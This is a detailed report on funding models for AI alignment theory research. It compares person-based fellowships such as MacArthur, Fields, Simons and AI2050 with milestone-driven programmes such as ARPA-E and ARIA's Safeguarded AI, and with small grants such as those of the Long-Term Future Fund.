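The MacArthur Fellowship grew out of a 1976 article in the *American Heart Journal*, in which George Burch argued that truly creative people should have free time to be alone and think, without grant applications, reviewing committees or pressure to publish. A board member showed the article to his colleagues in 1978. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the board wanted to pay fellows enough to live decently without other work, and for long enough to set their own agenda. The award is now $160,000 a year for five years.

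The foundation asks people who know a field well to nominate candidates, in confidence, for a few months. Each nomination is a one- or two-page letter. Staff then collect samples of the nominee's work and letters from other experts, and a confidential committee of about 12 people recommends winners to the board. The process takes at least nine months and sometimes several years. The foundation receives about 2,000 nominations a year, and only 1% to 1.5% succeed that year, though the others can win later.

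Experts still judge the nominees' records, so they could penalise unusual work, as researchers found happened at the European Research Council. But nominees generally don't know anyone is considering them, so they can't adapt their plans to please the committee. The foundation also favours people if the money would free them from some limitation, which should help a theorist who has to teach or do other work for a living.

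Few MacArthur fellows are theorists in fields close to alignment. The 2026 class of 20 includes Vincenzo Vitelli, a theoretical physicist, and Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher who uses cognitive science, alongside poets, historians and a choreographer (Boston 25 News, *The MacArthur Foundation’s ‘genius’ fellows*, 2026).

### What fellows did afterwards

The MacArthur Foundation has reviewed its fellowship programme twice in depth, mainly by asking people what they thought of it. In 2012, 93% of the 300 fellows who responded said the award had improved their financial stability, and 88% said it had given them more opportunity to express their creativity. According to the foundation's summary of that review, *MacArthur Fellows Program*, the evaluators didn't try to catalogue what fellows went on to accomplish and saw no suitable group to compare them with.

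The second survey, in 2023, covered what had changed because of the fellowship. In the MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows Program* (2024), 73% of respondents said they had continued in the same direction and 29% said they had changed direction (they could choose both). Among scientists, 41% had changed direction. Most respondents said the award had made them more confident, but some felt they had to live up to the "genius" label, and one mentioned pushing harder to minimise failure, roughly the opposite of what Burch had in mind. Fewer than half of the fellows answered either survey, and those who had benefited from the award may have been more likely to reply.

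*Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients* (Nepomuceno, Bayer and Ioannidis, 2023), an independent study, looked instead at the publications of 119 scientists who became MacArthur Fellows between 2004 and 2013. It compared each fellow's papers from the three years ending in the award year with those from the second to fourth years after it, and gave both sets the same length of time to collect citations.

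The median fellow published one more paper in the later period. Total citations hardly changed, with a median fall of two, but citations per paper fell by a median of 3.3, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). Fellows under 42 tended to gain total citations and older fellows tended to lose them, though the younger fellows' gain could easily be due to chance.

These figures don't show that the fellowship failed. The later period falls entirely within the five years of funding, so a fellow who spent that time learning a new subject might have few results yet. The study also left out 29 fellows with fewer than 100 career citations, which makes sense for a study of citations but may have removed some of the people with the most unusual careers.

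The harder problem, which Ricón illustrated with fund managers, is that the committee chooses people after a success that may have been partly luck. Suppose it picks a scientist who averages 200 citations just after a good spell that brought 300. An award that raised the average to 250 would still seem to reduce citations by a sixth. The committee also looks for people on the verge of a discovery, whose citations might rise even without the money. A before-and-after comparison can't separate either effect from that of the fellowship.

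The foundation seems too quick to rule out a comparison group, because it already has files on people its committee seriously considered but didn't choose. Some of them win in later years, and the committee's preferences would bias the comparison, but it would still be better than none. Two economists have built a similar comparison group for mathematicians from public records.

### Fields medallists and the mathematicians who missed out

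The International Congress of Mathematicians has usually awarded two to four Fields Medals every four years, and only to people under 40 at the start of that year. These limits exclude many mathematicians who are just as good. Oded Schramm's obituary in the *New York Times* said he would almost certainly have won in 2002 if he had been born three weeks and a day later.

In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) used this arbitrariness to study how the medal affects its winners. They compared 47 medallists with 43 "contenders", who had won at least one of six other major mathematics prizes but not the Fields Medal. To make the groups similar, they kept only the contenders whose papers from their years of eligibility had the most citations. Both groups published about 3.4 papers a year between the ages of 20 and 39. The table shows how the medallists changed after the award, relative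 to how the contenders changed after their last chance to win.

| Measure | Relative change among medallists |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | About 1.4 fewer |
| Papers per year, leaving out years with none | 24% fewer |
| Chance of publishing anything in a given year | 11.8 points lower |
| Chance that the year's papers are among the most cited in mathematics | 15.6 points lower |
| Chance that nobody ever cites the year's papers | 5.3 points higher |
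| Chance that a paper is in a distant field | 16 to 21 points higher |

One weakness is that Borjas and Doran used the Abel and Wolf Prizes to find contenders. Juries tend to award these prizes late in a career, to people who kept doing good work, so medallists would look worse by comparison even if the medal had no effect. But Borjas and Doran got similar results when they excluded everyone who had won either prize, so this bias probably doesn't explain the decline.

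The last row of the table is the most relevant to exploratory research. The American Mathematical Society sorts papers into 73 fields. For each mathematician, Borjas and Doran took the two fields with the most early-career papers, plus up to 15 fields closely related to each, and counted any paper outside this set as a move into an unfamiliar field. Before the medal year, such moves made up about 5% of papers in both groups. Afterwards the share rose to 10% for contenders and 25% for medallists.

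Borjas and Doran estimated that a paper in an unfamiliar field takes about 0.2 years longer, and that the medal led to 0.6 more such papers a year (15% of the four papers that mathematicians in both groups were publishing annually when the medallists won). At 0.2 years each, the extra time on these papers comes to about 12% of a medallist's year, which would account for half of the 24% fall in output.

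The other half may be leisure, travel or the duties of fame, but some of it could also be exploration. A medallist who spent a year on a biological problem, made no progress, and returned to geometry would have published less without appearing to change fields.

### Does this count against freedom?

The result is evidence against giving a proven mathematician freedom if the funder wants as many good papers as possible, but for a funder that wants exploration, it is some of the best evidence that secure theorists explore. The medal comes with only about $15,000, but its prestige brings job offers and research funding. Mathematicians also need no laboratory, so the result reflects their greater security more than an increase in what they can afford to do. This makes the study closer to alignment theory than any from biomedicine, although most alignment theorists have much weaker reputations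 than medalists.

Borjas and Doran point out that some of the medallists' moves were very valuable. David Mumford went from pure mathematics to the study of vision and pattern recognition, René Thom developed catastrophe theory, and Stephen Smale helped to found the mathematics of chaos. Smale is a weaker example because he made his best-known discovery about chaos around 1960, six years before his medal. We also can't infer much about the average move from three famous cases out of 47 medallists.

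The fall in highly cited work is more worrying. Medallists had more flops and fewer hits than their controls, whereas HHMI investigators had more of both. The data may explain part of this, because the American Mathematical Society counts citations from only a limited set of journals. A medallist's work on vision could look like a flop if mainly biologists cited it.

But the difference may also be real, since the two awards treat later success differently. HHMI investigators were eventually reviewed on their results. The Fields Medal is permanent, so in Manso's terms it tolerates failure but doesn't reward later success. Participants on a fixed wage in the lemonade-stand experiment were in a similar position, and they explored less carefully than those who would share in later profits. Other prizes may also have different effects. Borjas and Doran later noted that two studies of the John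 Bates Clark Medal, for economists under 40, reached conflicting results.

A funder with a particular cause also has to care which fields people move into. The medal raised the relative chance of publishing in applied areas, such as biology, statistics or economics, by about 75%. MacArthur lets its fellows move into any field, but an alignment funder would get little from a theorist who switched to biology. It could avoid this by letting fellows work on anything within alignment, much as NIH lets MIRA holders follow new ideas within an institute's mission. The tendency to change fields might also help alignment, because mathematicians and computer scientists with secure funding may be willing to move into it.

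### Fellowships for mathematicians and AI researchers

The Simons Foundation supports mathematicians, theoretical physicists and theoretical computer scientists as Simons Investigators. Universities nominate the candidates. Each Investigator receives $100,000 a year in research support for five years, and the foundation may renew it for another five. WIA Report's *Three Women Are Among the Inaugural Class of 21 Simons Investigators* (2012) described the money as having no strings attached and said that the first 21 recipients hadn't known they were under consideration.

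Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, became a Simons Investigator in 2017 and took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. The award may not have influenced this decision, and he also had a university post to return to.

A separate programme, the Simons Foundation's *Simons Fellows in Mathematics*, pays for up to half of a year's sabbatical, with a maximum of $162,000, so that mathematicians can do research for a whole year instead of a single term. The fellow's university pays for the rest of the leave. Fellows can use the salary money only to replace academic-year pay, so they must already have an academic salary. The foundation expects to make up to 50 awards for sabbaticals starting in 2027 or at the beginning of 2028.

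AI2050, run by the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, is closer to alignment in subject but gives researchers less freedom. Schmidt Sciences asks them to imagine that AI has greatly benefited society by 2050, and funds work on the "hard problems" that people would have had to solve first. The 2026 cohort has six Senior Fellows and 22 Early Career Fellows, according to ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers.

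AI2050 chooses outstanding people, but its awards can come with a described topic. One 2026 fellow's award is for addressing data scarcity in drug discovery (University of Toronto, *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*, 2026). The programme is therefore better seen as a mixture of person-based and project funding than as a no-strings fellowship. Its first fellows, in 2022, included the prominent alignment researcher Stuart Russell, whose group at Berkeley has studied how to design AI agents that let people switch them off.

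### Reward, freedom and signal

An award can reward past work, give someone freedom for future work, or signal to others that the person deserves support. John Charles Fields wanted his medal both to recognise finished work and to encourage more of it. Its cash value is too small to buy much time, so any freedom it gives comes mostly from the signal. A Simons sabbatical does buy time, but it is much less famous.

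MacArthur Fellowships provide all of these benefits, and the signal is a large part of their value. In the 2023 survey, 65% of fellows said the award had given them access to professional opportunities they wouldn't otherwise have had, and 37% had received money from new sources, though a few said it had become harder to raise money elsewhere.

Signals seem to matter most for people who aren't yet well known, as Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found in *Matthew* (2012), a study of HHMI appointments. A prize may also help a whole field. Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon finds study* describes an analysis of 400 prizes led by Brian Uzzi at Northwestern University. In the decade after a field won a prize, its productivity rose rapidly and it attracted and kept more scientists. But juries may favour fields that are already about to grow, so the prizes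 may not have caused all of these gains.

A theorist without a university post most needs freedom, which for them means a salary. They need the signal next, because their funding will run out and the next funder or employer may have no other easy way to judge them. The reward matters least, except as a way of paying for work they have already done.

Fellowships that offer freedom mostly go to people who already have some through a university job. Simons Investigators need a university to nominate them, and Simons Fellows need one to pay for half of their leave. All three of the AI2050 fellows at Carnegie Mellon University described in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) are faculty members. The MacArthur Foundation pays individuals directly, "with or without institutional affiliations", but a theorist has to become known to one of its nominators.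 Independent alignment researchers have instead relied mostly on small grants that they can apply for themselves.

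## How have milestone-driven programmes funded alignment theory?

In a milestone-driven programme, a director decides what the research should achieve and pays teams to reach agreed results by agreed dates, whereas a MacArthur fellow chooses what to work on and owes nobody a result. The main attempt to fund alignment-related theory through milestones is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA relaxed this approach for its theorists, who could change problems after discussing it with the director. It later cancelled another part of the programme because of faster progress in AI, not because of a missed milestone.

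### How a programme director runs research

The US Department of Defense created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Other departments have copied it, including the Department of Energy with ARPA-E. *Funding Breakthrough Research: Promises and Challenges of the “ARPA Model”* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how the two agencies work.

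The agency hires a scientist or engineer as a programme director for three to five years. The director looks for a little-explored technology, discusses it with researchers and likely users, and proposes a programme to the agency's leaders. At ARPA-E this can take half a three-year term. The director then picks the teams, perhaps ten with $3 million each, and agrees technical milestones with them. Teams report every quarter, and the director can change their milestones, budget or deadline, or end the project.

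The best argument for this method is that some goals need parts that fit together. For example, a program that checks proofs is useless if everyone writes their proofs in a mathematical language it doesn't support. Researchers who each choose their own problem may never produce compatible parts, but a director can see which part is missing and pay someone to make it.

Clear targets also let outsiders check results. For a 2010 programme on storing electricity, ARPA-E considered only proposals with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, far below the usual cost at the time. Anyone could later compare a battery's cost with that figure, and the energy industry adopted it as a benchmark.

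Finally, a director who can stop failing projects frees money for others, as in the early-stopping models, and can take more risks at the start. ARPA-E's directors seem to do this. According to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* (2017), 49% of the agency's projects would not have been funded if it had simply chosen the proposals with the best review scores. Among proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to choose those that reviewers disagreed about, whereas review panels elsewhere seem to do the opposite. The National Academies found no sign that these choices led to worse results, but too few projects had finished for a proper test.

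Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues accept that taking control away from researchers could hinder exploration, but reply that in these agencies the directors do the exploring, by choosing goals and backing several rival approaches. This relies heavily on a single director's judgement and requires measurable goals, with smaller goals along the way. They doubt that the method would suit NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which aims to transform our understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand it. Alignment theory has the same problem because it has no agreed measure of progress.

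DARPA's reputation isn't good evidence for strict milestones either, because the agency has often done without them. In the 1960s and 1990s it favoured broad calls for proposals and choosing the right people. It was mainly in the mid-1970s and from 2001 to 2008 that its directors emphasised "go/no-go" reviews, which can end a project. The network that grew into the internet began in the 1960s, one of the looser periods.

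### How often ARPA-E changed or ended projects

Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who study research funding, obtained and analysed ARPA-E's internal records, and the National Academies used their analysis. The average award was $2.3 million. Each quarter, the director rated a project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed major milestones and might not recover. The table shows how ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

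| Rating this quarter | Green next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Red next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green** | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| **Yellow** | 21% | 71% | 8% |
| **Red** | 5% | 29% | 66% |

Projects often missed milestones, but this rarely ended them. Directors gave a yellow or red rating in 45% of quarters, yet ended only 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. The true share may be higher, because the National Academies describe all 440 projects as completed but elsewhere count only 234 as completed by the end of 2015. If all 25 were among those 234, the share would be 11%. Even a project with a red rating had a one in three chance of a better rating the next quarter.

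Directors changed the plan far more often than they ended the project. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had such a change in at least a quarter of their reviews. These figures are too low, because the database didn't record changes to a milestone's target or date. On average, projects ran six months longer and cost $200,000 more than planned.

When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out what it had learned. If the target had been too ambitious, the director might lower, postpone or drop it. If a team met its milestones easily, the director might make the later ones harder. This is closer to the feedback that helps exploration in Manso's model than to a contract that stops paying at the first failure. But raising the target after a success gives teams a reason not to do too well too early.

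In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that directors responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. Projects whose time or funding was cut were also less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. They conclude that active management can make research funding more productive if the funder also takes large risks at the start.

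The records show only that directors noticed trouble and acted on it. Some of the weak projects might have recovered by themselves, and there was no comparable group of energy projects that ARPA-E left alone to test this. ARPA-E also mostly revised milestones instead of enforcing them, so its experience provides little evidence about what happens when a funder does enforce them.

### The theorists in Safeguarded AI

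Safeguarded AI began with a plan for using powerful AI systems without having to trust them. People would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and set a limit on the probability of harm. An AI system would propose a controller for something such as a power grid, along with a proof that the probability of harm would stay within the limit. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller.

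All this requires a language for writing the models, limits and proofs. Existing languages each suit some kinds of system, such as chemical reactions or computer networks, but not others. ARIA explained in its call for theory proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), that it was starting with theory because most of the programme depended on it. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects now includes 22 theory projects. University researchers lead most of them, but two of the leaders are independent.

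The theorists had one joint deliverable, a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. ARIA planned to choose one of the theorists as lead author after the first phase and have the definition written in the second.

ARIA chose theorists mainly on their plans. It asked for a proposal of up to four pages and discouraged CVs, though it also judged applicants' skill and motivation. Applicants had to state their problem using formal criteria that a proof-checking program such as Lean could in principle verify, and compare two or three ways of solving it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme TA1.1 Call* (2024) also required key milestones and a plan for the first three, six and twelve months.

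The milestones were fairly flexible. ARIA suggested that success might mean proving three properties of a mathematical construction. It also expected some theorists to discover that their problem "isn't quite 'right'" or couldn't be solved. They could then propose a different one, but had to discuss it with the programme director and probably with the other teams. This is easier than getting NIH's written consent to change the aims of an R01, because the director knows the programme and can respond in a conversation. It still isn't person-based funding, because the new problem has to serve the programme.

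ARIA also planned to survey all the teams twice a year about who was using whose work and who was good to work with. It wanted to use the answers to approximate each team's Shapley value, a game theory measure that divides credit within a group by averaging how much each member adds over every order in which the group could have formed. If a definition and a proof are worth nothing separately but 10 units together, each gets 5 units of credit. A theorist whose definition makes other people's proofs possible would therefore get credit that a count of theorems would not give. But colleagues can only report what they have found useful so far, so a definition that nobody needs for another two years would score badly.

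The tightest constraint was probably time. ARIA expected to sign contracts by early September 2024 and to decide on a second phase in March 2025, about six months later. Teams that wanted to continue would have to submit a new proposal and compete with newcomers for an estimated £1.9 million, a little over half the first year's maximum. A theorist with six months to impress a funder has good reason to choose a problem that is sure to produce some result.

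ARIA gave the engineers more time than the theorists. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, the teams building the software and its user interface would have 27 to 30 months, with a go/no-go decision after 12. ARIA probably reviewed the theorists' work soonest, even though it was the least predictable, because the engineers needed the theorists' language before they could build software for it. Coordination is the method's main strength, but here it put the theorists under the most time pressure.

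### What can be a milestone in theory?

One of the 22 projects is Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, led by Vanessa Kosoy at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a non-profit. Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of agents that learn about a world too complicated for them to model exactly. In her approach, called infra-Bayesianism, an agent considers a set of probability distributions rather than just one, and picks the action that does best under the least favourable of them.

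This example illustrates that kind of work but doesn't come from Kosoy's contract. Suppose an AI system has a main controller and a backup, and all we know is that each fails with a probability between 10% and 30%. To find the chance that both fail, we need to define how the two combine. If we treat them as independent, both fail at most 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If we allow any kind of dependence, they might always fail together, up to 30% of the time. A safety rule that allows both to fail at most 10% of the time is therefore met under the first definition but could be broken under the second.

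A theorist could promise to prove a lemma about one of these definitions, such as that combining two convex sets always gives another convex set if we allow any dependence. The funder can set a deadline, and a computer can check the proof.

A theorist could also promise to settle whether the set of cases with independent components is convex, meaning that the average of any two cases in the set is also in it. A counterexample shows that it isn't. If each of two components fails 10% of the time in one case and 30% of the time in another, each fails 20% of the time in the average of the two cases. Both fail together 5% of the time (the average of 1% and 9%), whereas independent components would both fail 4% of the time. The average of two independent cases therefore isn't always independent. This question makes a good milestone as long as the contract counts a counterexample as a success. ARIA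 asked applicants when they expected to settle their question "if the answer is positive", which leaves a negative answer without a date.

Choosing the right definition can't be a milestone in the same way. If the backup learned from the same data as the main controller, the two may well fail in the same situations, so it's dangerous to treat them as independent. But if we allow any dependence, the limit may be too loose to be useful. The theorist probably needs a third definition that allows only the kinds of dependence that real systems have. Nobody can say how long it will take to find one, and no proof will show that it's the right one.

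A bad definition could meet a milestone that only asks for "a definition by month six". Asking for a definition with three stated properties, as ARIA's example does, is much better, but it still assumes that the theorist already knows which properties matter and that they are compatible. No set, for example, can contain every independent combination, contain nothing else and also be convex. Discovering this is a useful result, but under a strict contract it would count as a failure.

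Milestones therefore suit the work that follows a good definition better than they suit the search for one. A director could revise milestones as ARPA-E does, starting with a few agreed lemmas and writing new milestones once the theorist has a better definition. This works only if the director can judge whether a new definition is better or just an excuse for missing the old milestones.

### How ARIA changed the programme

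ARIA originally planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, the winning team would have proposed technical milestones, finalised them with the programme's staff, and then reported against them. In a first phase, ARIA allowed up to five teams three and a half months to prepare full proposals. It cancelled the competition in late 2025, shortly before those proposals were due.

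The programme's director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon be able to do most of the machine-learning team's planned work, and that he would probably select none of the applicants. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was an option, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

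Dalrymple praised ARIA for letting directors change direction before they have a complete picture. He was discussing his own decision on his employer's website, so his praise is unsurprising. But the decision does show the method at its best, because he avoided spending £18 million on abilities he expected to get anyway, before the winning team had hired anyone. A funder that had already promised the money for several years would have found it much harder to change course.

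ARIA used the director's power to change the programme's goal, and milestones had little to do with the change. No team had failed, because the main work hadn't started. A funder could keep this power without tying any payment to a dated result.

Other changes followed, as the table shows.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5 million in the first year, then an estimated £1.9 million | Continues, with a wider scope |
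| Software and user interface | £14.2 million over 27 to 30 months | Continues, with a wider scope |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled, with the money moved to the tools above |
| Applications | Power grids, clinical trials and other physical systems | Mainly cybersecurity, with the planned second phase dropped |

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, contracts, funding and objectives for the theory and software teams stayed the same. At ARPA-E, 70% of projects had at least one change of director, and Goldstein and Kearney found no link between these changes and projects missing milestones or ending early.

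The programme's purpose did change, though. Ammann explains in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that the original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a mathematical gatekeeper. She now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. The theorists still have to define a common language for models, limits and proofs. Ammann hopes it might do for uncertain knowledge what Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970 did for databases.

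Being part of a larger plan protected the theorists' funding. ARIA cancelled or redirected other parts of the plan but kept funding their work, because everything else still needed the language. However, a theorist who joined to help control very powerful AI systems may now be contributing mainly to secure software, even though their own research has not changed.

Safeguarded AI also covers only part of alignment theory. Most of its theory projects study how to describe systems and prove things about them, and few study what goals an AI system has or how it came to have them. Ammann says the programme's usefulness still depends partly on how aligned and reliable AI agents turn out to be. She treats this as something to monitor, which leaves the problem for others to solve.

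It is too early to judge the theory. In May 2026, Ammann still described the definition of the languages as something the programme aimed to deliver, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA has already committed the whole budget for theory and software, so the programme has no more money to offer theorists. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA now invites cybersecurity teams to work in eight-week cycles, after which a separate team attacks what they have built. Eight weeks may be enough to verify and test a piece of software, but it would be too short a time to look for a new definition.

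### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works on serious risks from AI, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. It is broader than ARIA's programme, which wanted parts of a single system. The Institute wants progress on two large questions, which its *Our priority research areas* lists as how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try in the first place.

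The Institute also suggests problems by field, including complexity theory, learning theory and game theory. A complexity theorist might ask how much a judge with little time can learn from two much more capable AI systems arguing opposite sides of a question. A learning theorist might ask when good behaviour in training guarantees good behaviour in new situations. A game theorist might look for rules under which an AI system does best by reporting honestly on another.

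Problems of this sort are easier to turn into milestones than alignment as a whole, because someone has already partly defined them. They also let mathematicians and computer scientists enter the subject without having to decide for themselves what matters. But a list contains only questions somebody has already thought of. A theorist who believes the listed problems are badly posed has to persuade the funder of this before getting money to work on a better one.

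The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had made its first awards to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. ARIA also contributes to the fund.

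Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and larger ones are possible (UK government's *The Alignment Project*). Recipients can also get computing resources, which matter less to theorists. The UK AI Security Institute now says that over £27 million went to the first round, which would make the average grant about £450,000. If a theorist costs £90,000 a year to employ, the average grant would pay for one person for five years or five people for one year, and the smallest grants would not cover one person for a year.

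These are project grants, since the Institute awards money for described pieces of work. But the teams share no deliverable like ARIA's, so one team's delay needn't hold up the others, and the funder has less reason to insist on deadlines. That should leave theorists more room to change approach, if their grant agreements allow it.

### Coefficient Giving's 2025 call

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has also used project funding on a large scale. In February 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. That was much more than the about $12 million that Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated it had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy was Transformer's main funder.

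Theory was a small part of the call. Most of the areas were for experiments on language models, such as testing whether they deceive people or finding out how they work inside. A few were clearly open to theorists. One was the theoretical study of inductive biases, the tendencies that make training settle on one solution when several would fit the data equally well. Another was estimating how often a model will misbehave when the behaviour is too rare to show up in tests. The call also invited work to clarify the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning systems much more capable than people.

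Applicants began with an expression of interest of about 300 words, so a theorist with an unusual idea could find out with little effort whether the funder was interested. But that theorist still competed with people who could name the model they would test and the experiment they would run, and a theorist who is looking for a definition can't be that specific.

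## How have individual alignment researchers been funded, and with what results?

Alignment theorists without a university post have mostly relied on small grants, often for six months or a year. For a long time, the Long-Term Future Fund was one of the few places where anyone could apply for such a grant. Its managers sometimes funded people whose research direction they doubted, and some of those people later did well-regarded work. But nobody has evaluated the grants thoroughly. None of the theorists described below was promised more than two years of funding at a time.

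### A fund for people the large funders missed

The fund began in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. It looked for early-stage work that needed smaller grants than a large foundation would usually consider. According to EA Funds, a first grant of $25,000, for example, often determines whether a pilot project runs.

In a public question session, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) guessed that most of its grantees would wait many months for an answer if they applied to Open Philanthropy instead, or would quickly hear that nobody had time to assess them and that they should try somewhere like the Long-Term Future Fund. This is one side's view, and another participant thought the manager had Open Philanthropy's figures wrong. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so in effect it was paying a small team to find people it couldn't assess itself.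 This is a form of regranting, in which a donor gives money to someone else to give away.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explain in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund leaned towards making a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. They thought relying on one manager's enthusiasm was more likely to find big successes than relying on a consensus in which nobody was thrilled. ARPA-E's directors seem to choose in a similar way, and this approach should spare unusual proposals some of the damage that panel discussions do.

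As a rule of thumb, the managers paid people about 70% of what they would earn in industry, to deter those who mainly wanted a salary with light supervision. In Manso's terms, the managers were worried about shirking, which is reasonable for a funder that barely knows its applicants.

### Growth, cuts and closure

The fund was small until 2022. It made 27 grants in the round described in *May 2021* (EA Funds, 2021) and 18 more by July, when it began accepting applications year-round (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). It made 34 in the last five months of 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*, 2021), and then 327 grants worth $12.16 million in 16 months (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023).

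| Period | Grants | Amount | Average grant | Applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to April 2021 | 27 | $1.65 million | $61,000 | not given |
| To July 2021 | 18 | $0.98 million | $55,000 | not given |
| August to December 2021 | 34 | $2.08 million | $61,000 | 54% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,000 | 50.0% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | $38,000 | 23.7% |

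The acceptance rates exclude applications that the managers rejected without a full assessment. Including them lowers the last two rates to 37.4% and 19.3%. The rates also cover everything the fund supported, including conferences, biosecurity and PhDs, so a theorist's odds may have differed.

Much of the drop came from the fund's own finances. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX removed a major source of funding for the field. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, and by its own estimate 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard. In July 2023 it had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending.

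There are no comparable totals for 2025 and 2026, but the lifetime figures show that the fund can't have kept up its 2022 pace after March 2024. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The five periods in the table account for 547 grants and $22 million, which leaves roughly 270 grants and $13 million for all the other years combined. EA Funds also stopped making grants in June and July 2025, and the fund no longer takes applications or donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

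Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gives several reasons in *Closing the LTFF*. The managers thought their other work was more valuable, and other grantmakers had moved into the area. Some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, also took a lot of time and created legal risk for the charity that hosted the fund. Over time he found that these constraints were influencing which grants he would consider.

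### John Wentworth and natural abstractions

In April 2021 the fund gave John Wentworth, an independent researcher, $35,000 to develop tools for testing what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, a project he introduced in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that, for most physical systems, only a small summary matters to anything far away. A gas has an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure. Another part of the hypothesis is that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind and that many different minds will learn roughly the same ones. If that is true of AI systems, researchers have a much better chance of finding human concepts inside a trained model.

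Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the decision, found the project exciting but said he would have supported Wentworth anyway. He wanted researchers with good past work to have "a sort of tenure", so they would feel comfortable pursuing ideas that excited only them. This is very close to HHMI's reasoning. But the grant was worth less than five months of Wentworth's income, which he put at about $90,000 a year around that time.

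Wentworth gave himself six months before he would reconsider. His progress report, also called *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, lists three main posts. One is the introduction, and another contains a result now known as the Telephone theorem. In a simple example, each person in a line adds a random even number to the number they heard and tells the next person the result. After enough steps, nobody can recover the original number, but everyone can still tell whether it was odd or even. According to the theorem, information can survive indefinitely along such a chain only in quantities that later steps preserve almost perfectly, such as whether the number is odd or even.

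The grant was for testing tools, so a funder using a milestone contract might have seen the theorem as a distraction. The fund instead referred a $50,000 follow-on grant to a private donor at the end of 2021. By 2022 Wentworth was also a mentor at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced ones.

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan later examined the whole line of work in *Natural Abstractions*. They separated its main claims, formally proved several of its results, including the Telephone theorem, and criticised its progress, relevance to alignment and research methods. Wentworth's ideas interested three other researchers enough for them to do serious work on them, though they had to make the mathematics rigorous themselves. This looks like a good result for $35,000, although we still don't know whether the theory will help anyone align an AI system.

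### Researchers who kept being renewed

Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical theory of learning agents ARIA later funded, came closest to steady support. The Long-Term Future Fund gave her $100,000 in late 2020 and later another $100,000, which covered half of her stipend for two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, paid the other half. Oliver Habryka, the manager who assessed the second grant, had read little of her central work and found nobody who could explain it to him simply, so he relied mostly on references. He guessed that her work would be valuable mainly for exposing mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works.

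Kosoy has kept to one research programme under several funders. This is some evidence that a determined theorist can sustain long-term research through a series of shorter awards, but it depended on the fund, MIRI and ARIA each agreeing in turn.

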